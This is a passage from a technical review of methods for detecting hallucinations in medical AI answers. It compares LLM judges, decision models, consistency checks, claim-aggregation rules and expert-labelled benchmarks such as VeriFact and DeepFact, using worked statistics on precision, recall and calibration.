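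Fan and colleagues tested the judge on a small set of just over 120 claims from 10 answers to research questions. Two postgraduate students labelled the claims, which took around 10 hours because they had to understand the cited papers first.

| Agreement between | Source exists | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The two students | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge and the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
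| An OpenAI model with web search and the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's judge leads the OpenAI model on content by three percentage points, or about four claims, so the ranking is uncertain, but HalluHard's judge costs about a third as much. In a second check, a person reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts on legal claims and agreed with 94% on citations and 86% on content. Neither check covered the medical questions.

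Many of the disagreements were about strictness. The judge rejected one citation because it gave an article's pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645. It also rejected a fair description of a book on learning because the answer added sample questions for physics students. The student raters disagreed with each other over similar cases. For decision support, it would help to report such failures separately, since a wrong page number doesn't affect anyone's treatment.

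### What CHECK does when the database has a gap

HalluHard's planner can keep searching when it finds nothing. CHECK has a fixed database, so it adds a second detector that needs no reference.

This detector uses the probabilities that a language model assigns, at each point in a text, to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which may be part of a word). CHECK feeds a finished answer through five models and records the probability each assigns to every word. It then calculates two main kinds of measure. Entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, is high when a model spreads its probability over many words and low when most of the probability is on one. Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *P* log(*P*/*Q*), measures how far one model's probabilities *P* are from another's, *Q*.

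Suppose three models are predicting the number after "the guideline recommends drug X at a filtration rate of", and consider only 30 and 45:

| Model | Probability of 30 | Probability of 45 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.47 |

Model A's high entropy suggests that it is guessing. Models B and C both look confident, but the divergence between them is about 2.5 bits (it would be 0 if their probabilities were identical), so at least one of them must be wrong. CHECK summarizes such measures over the whole answer and passes them to a classifier trained on answers labelled as factual or hallucinated.

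Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues distinguish three causes of hallucination. In confusion, the model lacks the answer, and its entropy is high. In confabulation, one model gives a false answer with high confidence but the others do not, so the divergence between them is high. In contamination, the models have learned the same falsehood from their training data. Entropy and divergence both look normal in this case, so only the database or a person can catch the error.

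CHECK combines its two detectors as follows:

| Database check | Classifier | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Fact | CHECK accepts the answer |
| Hallucination | Hallucination | CHECK flags the answer |
| Hallucination | Fact | A person reviews it for possible contamination |
| Fact | Hallucination | A person reviews it for a possible reasoning error |
| Coverage gap | Either | The classifier decides, and a person confirms |

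When there is a gap in the database, the classifier can still catch confusion and confabulation, but neither detector catches contamination. In medicine, this could easily happen with a threshold that has recently changed. If thousands of web pages still give the old figure and the database doesn't yet have the new one, the models will all give the old figure, and CHECK will rely on the human reviewer to catch the error.

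The classifier appeared to do very well on the trial questions, with an AUC of 0.95, meaning that it ranked a random hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a random factual one 95% of the time. Its accuracy was 91%, although labelling every answer "fact" would already have scored about 80%. There is less evidence on the gaps themselves. Reviewers examined the 10 gap answers that the classifier rated most likely to be hallucinated and the 10 it rated least likely, which should be the easiest cases, and agreed with it on 19 of the 20. The training data may also have made the task easier. The factual examples came largely from answers written with a summary and the hallucinated ones from answers written with only a title, so the classifier may have partly learned to tell these two kinds of answer apart.

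### Asking the model again

An older approach checks whether an answer is stable. SelfCheckGPT (2023) has the model answer the same question several times and compares each sentence of the original answer with the new answers. If the model has reliable information about the threshold for drug X, it should give the same number each time; otherwise the number should vary. The method needs neither a reference nor the model's probabilities, which made it popular for commercial models. SAC3 (2023) also rewords the question and puts it to a second model, because a model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer to the same wording.

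However, consistency only shows how stable a model's answer is. A model that learned the threshold of 30 from an old guideline will answer 30 in all 20 attempts, just as it would if 30 were correct. Rewording the question is unlikely to expose a mistake about the guideline itself, and a second model helps only if it learned something different.

Models often make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared decision models with ordinary language models as judges on tasks with human labels. The language models repeated more than 85% of the decision models' most confident errors, compared with the roughly half expected if errors were independent. The tasks involved scoring answers against written criteria rather than checking facts, but models probably share factual errors too, because they learn from much the same text.

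CHECK tested this approach on HealthBench, a set of realistic medical conversations. GPT-4o judged each answer five times with differently worded questions, and its majority verdict was right 96.2% of the time. A classifier using the probabilities of three Llama models reached 98.4%. But GPT-4o had created the hallucinated answers by falsifying good ones, so the test presumably includes few of the errors that models make consistently, which consistency methods are known to miss.

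### Judging the whole answer at once

A whole-answer judge doesn't need a claim extractor and usually doesn't need a search. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) includes its full prompts, which are fairly typical. Each prompt contains an instruction to review the entire response for one type of error, and descriptions of what does and does not count as that error. The rest of the prompt consists of the response, the question that prompted it and, if there is one, the source document.

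For answers based on a document, the prompt requires the judge to flag any substantive claim that the document doesn't support, even if the claim might be true. The judge must not flag an answer that "merely omits contextual details", so a judge that noticed the missing pancreatitis warning in the drug X answer would have to ignore it.

Some judges return a score instead of a verdict, for example from 1 for no error to 5 for a dangerous one. The developer must then choose a cutoff, such as flagging every answer that scores 3 or more. If the judge returns a probability for each level of severity, the developer must also choose which levels to count. Suppose it gives 0.35 to "no error", 0.25 to "minor error" and 0.40 to "serious error". The total probability of some error is 0.65, so a system that flags errors of any kind at 0.5 would flag this answer. A system that flags only serious errors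 at 0.5 would not, even though "serious error" is the most likely level.

Liu and colleagues use a cutoff of 0.5, which makes sense if a missed hallucination and a false alarm are equally bad, but in medicine they rarely are. If a missed hallucination does harm *M* and a false alarm does harm *F*, flagging an answer does less expected harm than letting it through when its probability of being hallucinated is above *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff falls to 0.1. This calculation assumes that one in ten answers given a probability of 0.1 is in fact hallucinated, which is often untrue.

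Judging the whole answer at once has advantages. HalluHard does this for code, because a function that looks invented on its own may be defined a few lines earlier. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) also found that a basic language-model judge was competitive with leading specialized detectors on answers based on retrieved documents. A later section covers whether such judges agree with clinicians.

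When a judge only labels a whole answer "hallucinated", the doctor cannot see which statement is wrong or how it differs from the guideline, and so still has to check the whole answer. A judge can write an explanation, but the doctor has to verify that too unless it quotes the source. Whole-answer judges may also overlook a single error among many correct statements. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a judge from Perplexity flagged 96% of the answers with three or more hallucinated passages but only 57% of those with one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol flagged 99% and 91%, respectively.

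### Decision models as cheap judges

The Perplexity judge is a decision model, a new kind of model that chooses among answers the developer has listed in advance. It returns a probability for each option and writes no text. It is fast and cheap because it evaluates all the options in one step instead of writing an answer word by word. The first commercial decision model was Jev, which TypeSafe released in September 2026 (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026, *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*). OpenAI soon followed with a service based on GPT-6 Luna, which it says is up to 10 times as fast as the same model used normally (OpenAI, 2026, *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*). Both services handle yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions and scoring (Willison, 2026, *Release*). Jev costs 4.2 cents per million input tokens and OpenAI's service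 costs 10 cents, and neither charges for output.

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues compared five decision models with GPT-6 Sol, an ordinary language model, on 9,852 items from six existing datasets. They divided hallucinations into five types. A factual contradiction conflicts with known facts about the world, and a factual fabrication is invented or unverifiable. A context inconsistency conflicts with the source document or isn't supported by it. A logical inconsistency occurs when the answer contradicts itself. An instruction inconsistency occurs when the answer doesn't follow the user's instructions, which would not usually count as a hallucination in decision support. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. Guessing would score 50%.

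| Type | Perplexity | Jev | GPT-6 Luna | Cloudflare's clef | Liquid AI's d1 | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | 78.9% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 72.1% | 67.8% | 81.6% |
| Factual fabrication | 79.9% | 80.7% | 82.7% | 71.2% | 70.5% | 82.0% |
| Context inconsistency | 82.7% | 82.5% | 64.0% | 68.2% | 75.8% | 82.7% |
| Logical inconsistency | 73.3% | 69.0% | 67.0% | 61.3% | 58.5% | 77.1% |
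| Instruction inconsistency | 71.1% | 61.8% | 54.2% | 64.5% | 62.5% | 78.9% |

The best decision model is close to GPT-6 Sol on the first three types and clearly behind on the last two. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when comparing Jev with GPT-6 Astra, a larger OpenAI model. Jev was within about three points of Astra where a judge could decide from the text alone, but 7 to 28 points behind on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles. In the drug X answer, a decision model would probably do well on the wrong threshold but badly on the conclusion "so drug X will not harm his kidneys".

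Equal scores can hide very different behaviour. On context inconsistency, the type closest to checking an answer against a guideline, Perplexity's model and GPT-6 Sol both score 82.7%. Perplexity's model misses 31.5% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 3.2% of the good ones. GPT-6 Sol misses 5.9% and wrongly flags 28.8%. Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 answers through each, and 50 contain a hallucination:

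| | Hallucinated answers caught | Hallucinated answers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 34 | 16 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47 | 3 | 274 |

About six in seven of GPT-6 Sol's flags would be false alarms, and doctors might soon stop reading the flags. About half of the flags from Perplexity's model would be correct, but it would miss a third of the hallucinations. Which model is better would depend on who reads the flags and how much time they have.

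The tie on context inconsistency also depends on which models wrote the answers. For answers from Llama 2 models, Perplexity's model scored 85% and GPT-6 Sol 78%. For answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the strongest of the old models in that dataset, GPT-6 Sol scored 80% but Perplexity's model scored only 54%, barely better than guessing. That 54% is probably the most worrying number in the study, because doctors now use far stronger models than any of these.

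The datasets with artificial errors were also easier. On fabrications that GPT-4o had planted in otherwise good answers, Perplexity's model scored 94.8% and GPT-6 Sol 92.6%. On a dataset of mistakes that models had made without being asked to, the same two detectors scored 63.8% and 68.4%. The two datasets differ in other ways, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on any detector tested mainly on planted errors, including CHECK's classifier.

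#### Can their probabilities be trusted?

A well-calibrated judge is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Nearly every judge in the comparison was overconfident. Liu and colleagues measured calibration with expected calibration error, which groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a perfect score is 0. Four of the decision models had errors between 0.083 and 0.136, compared with 0.157 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.187 for GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its mistakes. Comparing GPT-6 Sol with the decision models is slightly unfair, because it had to state its confidence as part of its answer, while they return probabilities directly.

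The decision models' confidence was only moderately useful for finding their mistakes. When one correct and one wrong verdict were picked at random, the correct one had the higher confidence about 70% of the time. On some tasks, confidence may be worthless. Ibrahim and Zaki tested Jev on labelling empathy in conversations between people supporting each other. When its confidence was 0.9 or more, it was right 38.3% of the time, hardly better than the 37.1% from the most basic guess.

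#### What the savings buy

Judging all 9,852 items cost $30.80 with GPT-6 Sol, $0.54 with Jev and $0.21 with Perplexity's model. The decision models also answered in a fraction of a second, while GPT-6 Sol took about two seconds.

At these prices, a developer can afford to run several models. Liu and colleagues tested a cascade in which the best decision model for each type of error passes its least confident verdicts to the next model. This raised balanced accuracy to 82.2% on factual contradiction and 84.6% on both fabrication and context inconsistency, slightly above GPT-6 Sol, for 1% to 3% of its cost. The lead over GPT-6 Sol was no longer statistically significant when the researchers chose the settings on separate items, so it is safer to treat the two as tied. The cascade brought little or no improvement on logical and instruction errors.

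Li and colleagues instead passed Jev's uncertain verdicts to GPT-6 Astra. On two new sets of difficult questions, the combination matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy but sent it 74% of the items and saved only a quarter of the fee, since cheap judges save the most on easy material. Three dollars for about 1,000 answers is also very little compared with the cost of a doctor's time, so speed would be a better reason than price for a hospital to choose a decision model.

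### From eight verdicts to one

A whole-answer judge produces a single verdict directly. An extraction-based checker has to combine its verdicts, and the method can change the result as much as the quality of the verifier. Take a more careful invented answer about the same patient:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 1. The patient has type 2 diabetes. | Supported |
| 2. He had pancreatitis in 2019. | Supported |
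| 3. He could not tolerate metformin. | Not addressed |
| 4. His last recorded filtration rate was 41. | Supported |
| 5. That test was eleven months ago. | Supported |
| 6. The guideline's recommendation of drug X is weak. | Supported |
| 7. The guideline recommends drug X at a filtration rate of 30 or higher. | Contradicted |
| 8. The guideline advises against drug X after pancreatitis. | Supported |

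Here is what some common rules make of it:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Flag the answer if any claim lacks support | Flagged, because of claims 3 and 7 |
| Flag the answer if the reference contradicts any claim | Flagged, because of claim 7 |
| Flag the answer if more than 30% of its claims lack support | Not flagged (2 of 8, or 25%) |
| Report the share of claims without support | 25% |
| Report the share of contradicted claims, leaving out those not addressed | 14% (1 of 7) |
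| Average CHECK's scores (1 for a fact, 0.5 for a gap, 0 for a hallucination) | 0.81 |

Flagging an answer for a single bad claim makes sense when one error can do harm, but it makes longer answers more likely to be flagged by mistake, even when they are equally accurate. If the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of correct claims, and its mistakes are independent, an answer with eight correct claims has a 34% chance of a false flag (1 − 0.95⁸), and an answer with 30 has a 79% chance.

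One remedy is to require two judges to agree. *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) used this rule to check 22 models' answers to questions asked by people affected by pancreatic cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with web search, judged each claim separately. A claim counted as false only if both rejected it, and one false claim was enough to flag the answer. If the two judges' mistakes were independent, this would reduce the 34% chance of a false flag to 2%. If the second judge repeated 85% of the first one's mistakes, as in Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment, the chance would fall only to 29%. Requiring agreement also lets more errors through. In the example, if one judge finds an old version of the guideline with a threshold of 30, claim 7 passes and the answer isn't flagged.

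Zhao and colleagues reviewed 100 answers by hand and found that the checker had a false-positive rate of 5.8% and a false-negative rate of 3.2%, which is low for such long answers. But the checker flagged errors in only 6.0% of answers from the best models in their study. If its false-positive rate is similar for those models, false alarms could account for nearly all of the errors it flagged.

None of these rules weights claims by importance. The example answer gives the wrong threshold, but it also includes the pancreatitis warning, so a doctor who follows it will correctly avoid drug X. If claims 2 and 8 were replaced with two harmless true ones, that the patient is 68 and that he is male, the tally would still be six supported, one contradicted and one not addressed, and every rule in the table would give the same result. But the doctor would now see a filtration rate of 41, a limit of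 30 and no warning, and might well prescribe the drug. A checker could give more weight to claims that affect the treatment, but to detect the missing warning it would also need a list of what the answer should have mentioned.

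## Measuring a checker against domain experts

A hospital that is considering a checker needs to know what share of hallucinations it catches and what share of its flags are right. To calculate either figure, somebody first has to decide which claims are really hallucinated, and in a specialized field that usually means a domain expert. A sound test would go roughly like this:

1. Draw a random sample of answers that a model gave to real users.
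2. Have several experts label each claim independently. They should have the same evidence as the checker, and they should not know the checker's verdict or who wrote the text.
3. Settle disagreements by vote or discussion, but keep the original labels so that anyone can see how often the experts disagreed.
4. Have experts examine the checker's flags and its reasons, because it may have found errors that they missed.
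5. Have them examine a random sample of the claims that the checker accepted, with equal care.

None of the studies below does all five. A test that examines only the flags, like the cardiology audit in the next section, can measure precision but not recall.

Testing on real answers matters because planted errors can be far too easy to find. Chen and colleagues trained a small model to detect hallucinations and tested it on three datasets. Its F1 was 0.996 on the dataset where GPT-3.5 had written wrong answers on request, but only 0.67 and 0.66 on the two with errors that models had made naturally.

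Human labels can also be wrong. For their dataset, TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators to compare answers with source passages of up to about 94,000 characters. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. The researchers therefore collected up to six labels for each sentence.

Labels from a language model are cheaper than human labels, but they can make other language models look much more accurate than they are. Chen and colleagues had a leading model label their test answers, and it was right 74.9% of the time. A judge given nearly the same prompt, plus three examples, scored an F1 of 0.93 against the model's labels but only 0.69 against the human ones. The first score is higher mostly because the judge and the labeling model make similar mistakes.

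### How VeriFact checks a hospital summary

For the test of VeriFact, the Stanford system that checks hospital summaries against patient records, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling statements. Chung and colleagues describe a pipeline with four steps:

1. A language model splits the summary into atomic claims. In a second version of the test, ordinary software splits it into sentences.
2. The system splits every note in the patient's record in the same way and stores the resulting facts in a searchable database.
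3. For each claim, it retrieves between 5 and 50 facts, along with the type of note each came from and, in some settings, the date.
4. A judge labels the claim "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed" and gives a reason. "Not supported" covers claims that the record contradicts and claims that it supports only in part.

The paper includes VeriFact's output for a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. VeriFact marked 27 of the 30 claims in his summary as supported. It marked as unsupported a claim that doctors had intubated him because of worsening septic shock, since the nursing notes showed they had done so for a procedure. It also found no mention in his records of the vomiting that the summary described. A doctor could check these two flags in a minute or two.

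The same open model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the AI summaries, extracted the claims and judged them. This makes the system easy to reproduce, but the model may miss some of its own errors.

Chung and colleagues varied the number of facts retrieved, the order in which the judge received them, whether the search covered only the current hospital stay or the whole record, and the search method. The search used embeddings alone, embeddings combined with word matching, or this combination followed by a second model that reranked the results. The figures below are VeriFact's agreement with the clinicians' final labels on AI-written summaries.

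| Retrieval setting | Atomic claims | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 5 facts, current stay, embeddings alone, most relevant first | 60.6% | 63.7% |
| 50 facts instead of 5 | 78.3% | 89.6% |
| Also searching the whole record | 83.2% | 91.2% |
| Also matching words and ranking again | 86.0% | 92.7% |
| Also listing the facts by date | 88.8% | 92.1% |

Every row uses the same judge, so the whole improvement comes from better evidence. Agreement was still rising at 50 facts, the most the researchers' hardware could handle.

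The order of the facts made little difference overall but could change individual verdicts. One claim was that a patient's altered mental state came from taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. VeriFact retrieved the same seven facts each time. When the most relevant facts came first, its verdict was "not supported", because the doctors' notes attributed his mental state to an infection. When the facts were in date order, its verdict was "supported", and it cited a nurse's note that he had taken Ambien instead of methadone, although the note didn't show that this had altered his mental state.

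### The clinicians' labels

The test used the records of 100 patients from a hospital in Boston. Each patient had two summaries of the same stay, one by the original doctor and one by the language model. Splitting the summaries into atomic claims and into sentences gave 13,290 statements, 9,108 of them claims. Because the claims and sentences come from the same text, the statements contain fewer than 13,290 independent pieces of information.

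Three clinicians labelled each statement without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written it. They used a searchable file of the patient's notes. The majority label became the expert ground truth. On 478 statements all three chose different labels, so two more clinicians labelled these. If those two disagreed, they discussed the statement with a third until they reached a consensus.

This procedure is careful but has limits. The clinicians all co-authored the study. They averaged five years of practice, and their fields ranged from anesthesiology to pediatrics, so many were judging cases outside their specialty. They treated the record as the truth, even though records can contain old mistakes that doctors have copied from note to note. They also labelled only statements from the summaries, so the test does not measure omissions.

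The results here come from the study's preprint, which was later published in *NEJM AI*. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the current release of the data, which has 13,070 statements and adds verdicts from newer judges, including versions of Qwen 3 and Gemma 3.

### Does VeriFact exceed clinicians?

The preprint's abstract compares 92.7% agreement for VeriFact with a highest agreement of 88.5% between clinicians, and suggests that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician's ability to check facts. However, the 92.7% is for sentences and the 88.5% is for atomic claims. VeriFact and the clinicians score about the same on claims (88.8% and 88.5%), but VeriFact appears clearly ahead on sentences (92.7% and 84.7%).

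But even the two figures in each of these pairs measure different things. VeriFact's figure is its agreement with a consensus, while the clinicians' figure is the agreement between two individuals, either of whom may have made a mistake. A consensus removes many of these mistakes, so it is easier to agree with.

The clinicians' agreement with the consensus can be estimated. When three clinicians split two to one, two of the three possible pairs disagree, but only one of the three clinicians disagrees with the majority. Disagreement with the majority is therefore about half of the disagreement between pairs. For claims in AI-written summaries, pairs disagreed 11.5% of the time, so a typical clinician disagreed with the majority about 6% of the time. (Three-way splits would lower the estimates below slightly.)

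| Text | Two clinicians agree | One clinician agrees with the majority (estimate) | VeriFact agrees with the final label (best setting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written, claims | 88.5% | 94% | 88.8% |
| AI-written, sentences | 84.7% | 92% | 92.7% |
| Doctor-written, claims | 73.3% | 87% | about 65% |
| Doctor-written, sentences | 66.6% | 83% | about 67% |

The estimates somewhat favor the clinicians, because each clinician's own vote helped form the majority. A fairer test would compare each clinician, and VeriFact, with a consensus of other clinicians. The true figure for clinicians probably lies between those in the two clinician columns. So on AI-written summaries, VeriFact is roughly as good as a clinician at checking sentences and perhaps a little worse at checking claims.

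VeriFact did clearly worse on claims from the doctors' own summaries, even by the abstract's method of comparison. Doctors know things from the bedside and from notes missing from this dataset, so many of their statements have no support in the available record. VeriFact tended to label these "not supported" when the clinicians preferred "not addressed". When the researchers merged the two labels, agreement on claims rose to 79.2%. They warn that performance could drop similarly when a doctor adds new information to an AI draft.

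High agreement is also easy to achieve when nearly all statements are supported. Across the whole dataset, 10,835 of the 13,290 statements (82%) received at least one "supported" vote, and the share was higher in the AI-written summaries. For those summaries, Chung and colleagues report agreement as Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance but, unlike Cohen's kappa, stays high when most labels are the same. Suppose two clinicians each mark 90% of claims as supported, use only one other label and agree on 88.5% of claims. Their kappa is 0.36 and their AC1 is 0.86. The reported AC1 for AI-written claims was 0.88, which implies that more than 90% of the clinicians' labels were "supported". A program that marked every claim "supported" would therefore match the final labels roughly 90% of the time, about as often as VeriFact does, but would detect no errors.

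Agreement was much lower on possible errors, whose labels matter most for testing a checker. Pairs of clinicians agreed only 34.0% of the time on AI-written claims that at least one clinician had marked "not supported". The figure is low partly because of how these claims were selected, since one careless vote is enough to include a well-supported claim. But a two-to-one split gives 33% agreement and a unanimous vote gives 100%, so an average of 34.0% means that all three clinicians rarely chose "not supported". The final label on a suspected hallucination often depended on one person's vote, so these labels are the least reliable in the dataset.

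### DeepFact: testing the experts

Low agreement doesn't show who is right, and experts who agree can all be wrong. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured experts' accuracy directly by hiding claims with known answers among those the experts had to label. The claims came from deep research reports, which are long reviews that AI agents write after searching the scientific literature.

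The researchers recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory. Each specialist proposed six research questions in an area where they had published a peer-reviewed paper as first author. AI agents wrote a report on each question, and the specialist picked the three reports they felt most confident checking. The specialists knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

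About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests. Some were narrow claims, such as a single statistic, that the researchers had confirmed in the cited source. The rest were sentences from the reports in which the researchers had planted an error, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualifier. The test set contained 143 hidden claims, 120 of them with planted errors. Working alone, the specialists labelled only 60.8% of the 143 correctly. They got 56 wrong, so they must have missed at least 33 planted errors.

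The researchers then showed each specialist an AI checker's verdicts and reasons wherever the verdicts conflicted with the current labels. The specialist could change a label if the checker's evidence was better. The researchers repeated this with two more checkers, each stronger than the last.

| Round | Checker | Labels correct on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
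| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

In round 1, the specialists had been wrong and the checker right on 40 hidden claims, and the specialists accepted the correction on 32 of them. On 23 claims the specialists had been right and the checker wrong, and the checker misled them on only four. The specialists were therefore judging the evidence rather than deferring to the checker. But on 16 claims both had been wrong, and all 16 labels stayed wrong. Reviewing disagreements cannot fix errors that the expert and the checker share, so a test also needs to re-examine claims on which they agree.

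Specialists probably score higher than 60.8% on ordinary claims, because most of the hidden ones contained errors designed to look plausible. Even so, 60.8% is low for motivated people working in their own fields. Reading time is part of the explanation. The whole benchmark took more than 400 expert hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim, whereas VeriFact's clinicians needed about two and a half minutes per label. On the test set, the three later rounds together took about a third of the experts' time, less than the first round alone.

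DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checker, scored 83.4% on the finished benchmark with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. SAFE scored 55.9%. The comparison is not quite fair, because both versions of DeepFact-Eval had proposed revisions to the labels and SAFE had not. Huang and colleagues recognize that repeated revisions could tune a benchmark to the checkers that propose them. They plan to have experts review the labels again whenever updates change more than 5% of them. A simpler safeguard would be to score a new checker only on labels it had no part in revising.

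### Errors that models found in benchmark labels

Checkers can also find mistakes in datasets that researchers use as a standard. Atasoy and colleagues ran GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of news summaries, each labelled by three experts. Two people then reviewed summaries on which the two models and the original label did not all agree. They reviewed all 41 of these from QAGS-C, a set of 235 summaries, and the first 100 from the larger SummEval.

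When both models disagreed with the original label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases from QAGS-C and 55 of 63 from SummEval. In all, they overturned 22 of the 235 QAGS-C labels, or about 9%. This raised GPT-5 Mini's measured accuracy from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%, increasing Gemini's lead from 1.7 points to 6.0.

The study makes a good case that benchmark labels contain errors, but its design favoured the models. The reviewers, two computer scientists who co-wrote the paper, saw the models' verdicts and reasons before deciding, but had no reasons for the original experts' labels. If the reviewers still disagreed after discussion, the label was decided by a majority of five votes: their own two, the original label and the two models' verdicts. The reviewers' votes cancelled out, so the models' verdict prevailed whenever both models opposed the original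 label. The reviewers had agreed in 83% to 88% of cases before discussion, so the vote can have decided only a minority.

Reviewing only disputed cases also leaves shared mistakes uncorrected. If the models and the original experts all missed a hallucination, the summary stayed in the dataset labelled as correct, and the models' answers were counted as right. Huang and colleagues did a similar review of SciFact, an older set of scientific claims. They reviewed the cases in which DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the label, which raised the checker's estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%. Many of the old labels may well be wrong, but reviewing only one checker's apparent mistakes can raise that checker's score but not lower it. To measure the labels' error rate fairly, reviewers would also need to check a random sample of undisputed cases, without knowing which cases were disputed.

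### When an expert's label deserves to be the standard

An expert's label is most trustworthy when the expert can point to the evidence, such as the line of the guideline that gives the correct threshold for drug X. An expert who marks the metformin claim "not addressed" may, like a verifier, have missed the relevant note, especially when tired. A single expert's "not addressed" therefore deserves less trust than "contradicted", unless other people have also searched the record.

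Seniority and qualifications are weaker evidence of experts' accuracy than their results on claims with known answers. DeepFact's specialists were well qualified and reported high confidence, but they did badly on the hidden claims. Including a few known-answer claims in every batch would show how accurate the experts are on that kind of material, and would add little work. It would be best to take these from real model errors that earlier reviewers had confirmed, since invented errors may be easier or harder to spot.

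Experts should record their own label before they see the checker's. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether they agree with the checker's verdict or have just accepted it. They should still see the verdict afterwards, because DeepFact's specialists did much better once they could weigh a checker's evidence. Keeping the expert's labels from before and after shows how often the checker changed an expert's mind, and hidden claims show whether the change was usually an improvement.

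Some disagreements will still remain, and it is a mistake to force a label on them. With VeriFact's three labels, for example, reasonable people can differ over whether partial support counts as "not supported". A study could report a checker's score both on all claims and on only those where the experts clearly agreed, since a checker's errors are less worrying if they are mainly on disputed claims. Where no document can settle the matter, as with the clinicians' scores for mental health replies in a later section, a range of expert opinion may be the best standard available.

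### When errors are rare

Even with perfect labels, a checker's precision depends on how common hallucinations are. Take a checker with a recall of 78% and a specificity of 96%, and run it on 10,000 claims:

| | 8% of claims are false | 2% of claims are false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 800 | 200 |
| False claims flagged | 624 | 156 |
| False claims missed | 176 | 44 |
| Correct claims flagged by mistake | 368 | 392 |
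| Precision | 63% | 28% |

The formula is

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*))

where *r* is recall, *s* is specificity and *p* is the share of claims that are false. The checker is the same in both columns, but in the second one almost three in four flags are false alarms. To bring precision back to 63% when 2% of claims are false, its specificity would have to rise from 96% to about 99.1%. As models improve and make fewer errors, a checker that doesn't improve with them will become more of a nuisance.

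For this reason, a benchmark's precision figure is a poor guide to precision in a hospital. For TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues chose questions on which a model's answer shared few words with the correct one, because such answers are more likely to be wrong, and 35% of the answers in the benchmark contain hallucinations. This is a sensible way to collect enough errors to measure recall, but a hospital should recalculate precision using its own error rate.

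Experts' mistakes also distort a checker's measured performance more when hallucinations are rare. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 claims are false and that the experts find all of them, but also wrongly mark 2% of the correct claims as hallucinated, which would be an excellent error rate for a human annotator. Their list of hallucinations would then include 196 correct claims. A perfect checker would flag only the 200 false claims, so its measured recall would be 51%.

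Measuring recall takes a lot of expert time for a similar reason. When 2% of claims are false, the checker in the table accepts 9,452 claims, of which only 44 are false. Experts who examine 100 accepted claims will most likely find no errors, but that result is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3% among accepted claims. At that rate, the checker would have missed about 284 hallucinations, and its recall would be only 35%. If the experts examined 600 claims, they would find about three errors on average, which is enough for a very rough estimate. At the pace of VeriFact's clinicians, collecting three labels for each of those 600 claims would take about 73 hours.

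## Checking treatment advice against clinical guidelines

Clinical guidelines are easier to check against than most references because a typical recommendation specifies a patient group, a number and a grade for its strength. Two research groups have built systems that correct answers as well as check them. In these correction loops, a language model rewrites each claim the verifier flags, and the system checks the answer again until no flags remain or it reaches a limit. Correction makes false flags more dangerous, because the loop may turn a true statement into a false one and the doctor may see only the final answer.

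### The Munich oncology system

Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, describe a correction loop for cancer questions, which they built at the Technical University of Munich. In the main tests, every step ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from November 2024, which is now two years old:

1. The system finds the seven guideline passages most similar to the question, and the model answers from them.
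2. The model splits its answer into atomic facts, usually about seven.
3. For each fact, the system searches the guidelines again for seven passages, and the model labels the fact true or false.
4. The model rewrites each false fact and checks it again, up to three times.
5. The model rewrites the whole answer with the corrected facts.

Searching again for each fact worked better than reusing the passages from step 1. Step 3 also gives the model the original question, so it doesn't reject a patient's details just because no guideline mentions them. In the drug X case, the metformin claim would be in neither the question nor the guideline. With only two labels, the model would have to either accept the claim or "correct" it without evidence.

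Medical experts rated the results on four sets of questions. One of these, the tumour-board set, contains real cases from a meeting where specialists decide on cancer treatment.

| Question set | Questions | Recall | Specificity | Precision | Answers improved | Answers worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation (prostate cancer) | 50 | 78% | 96% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
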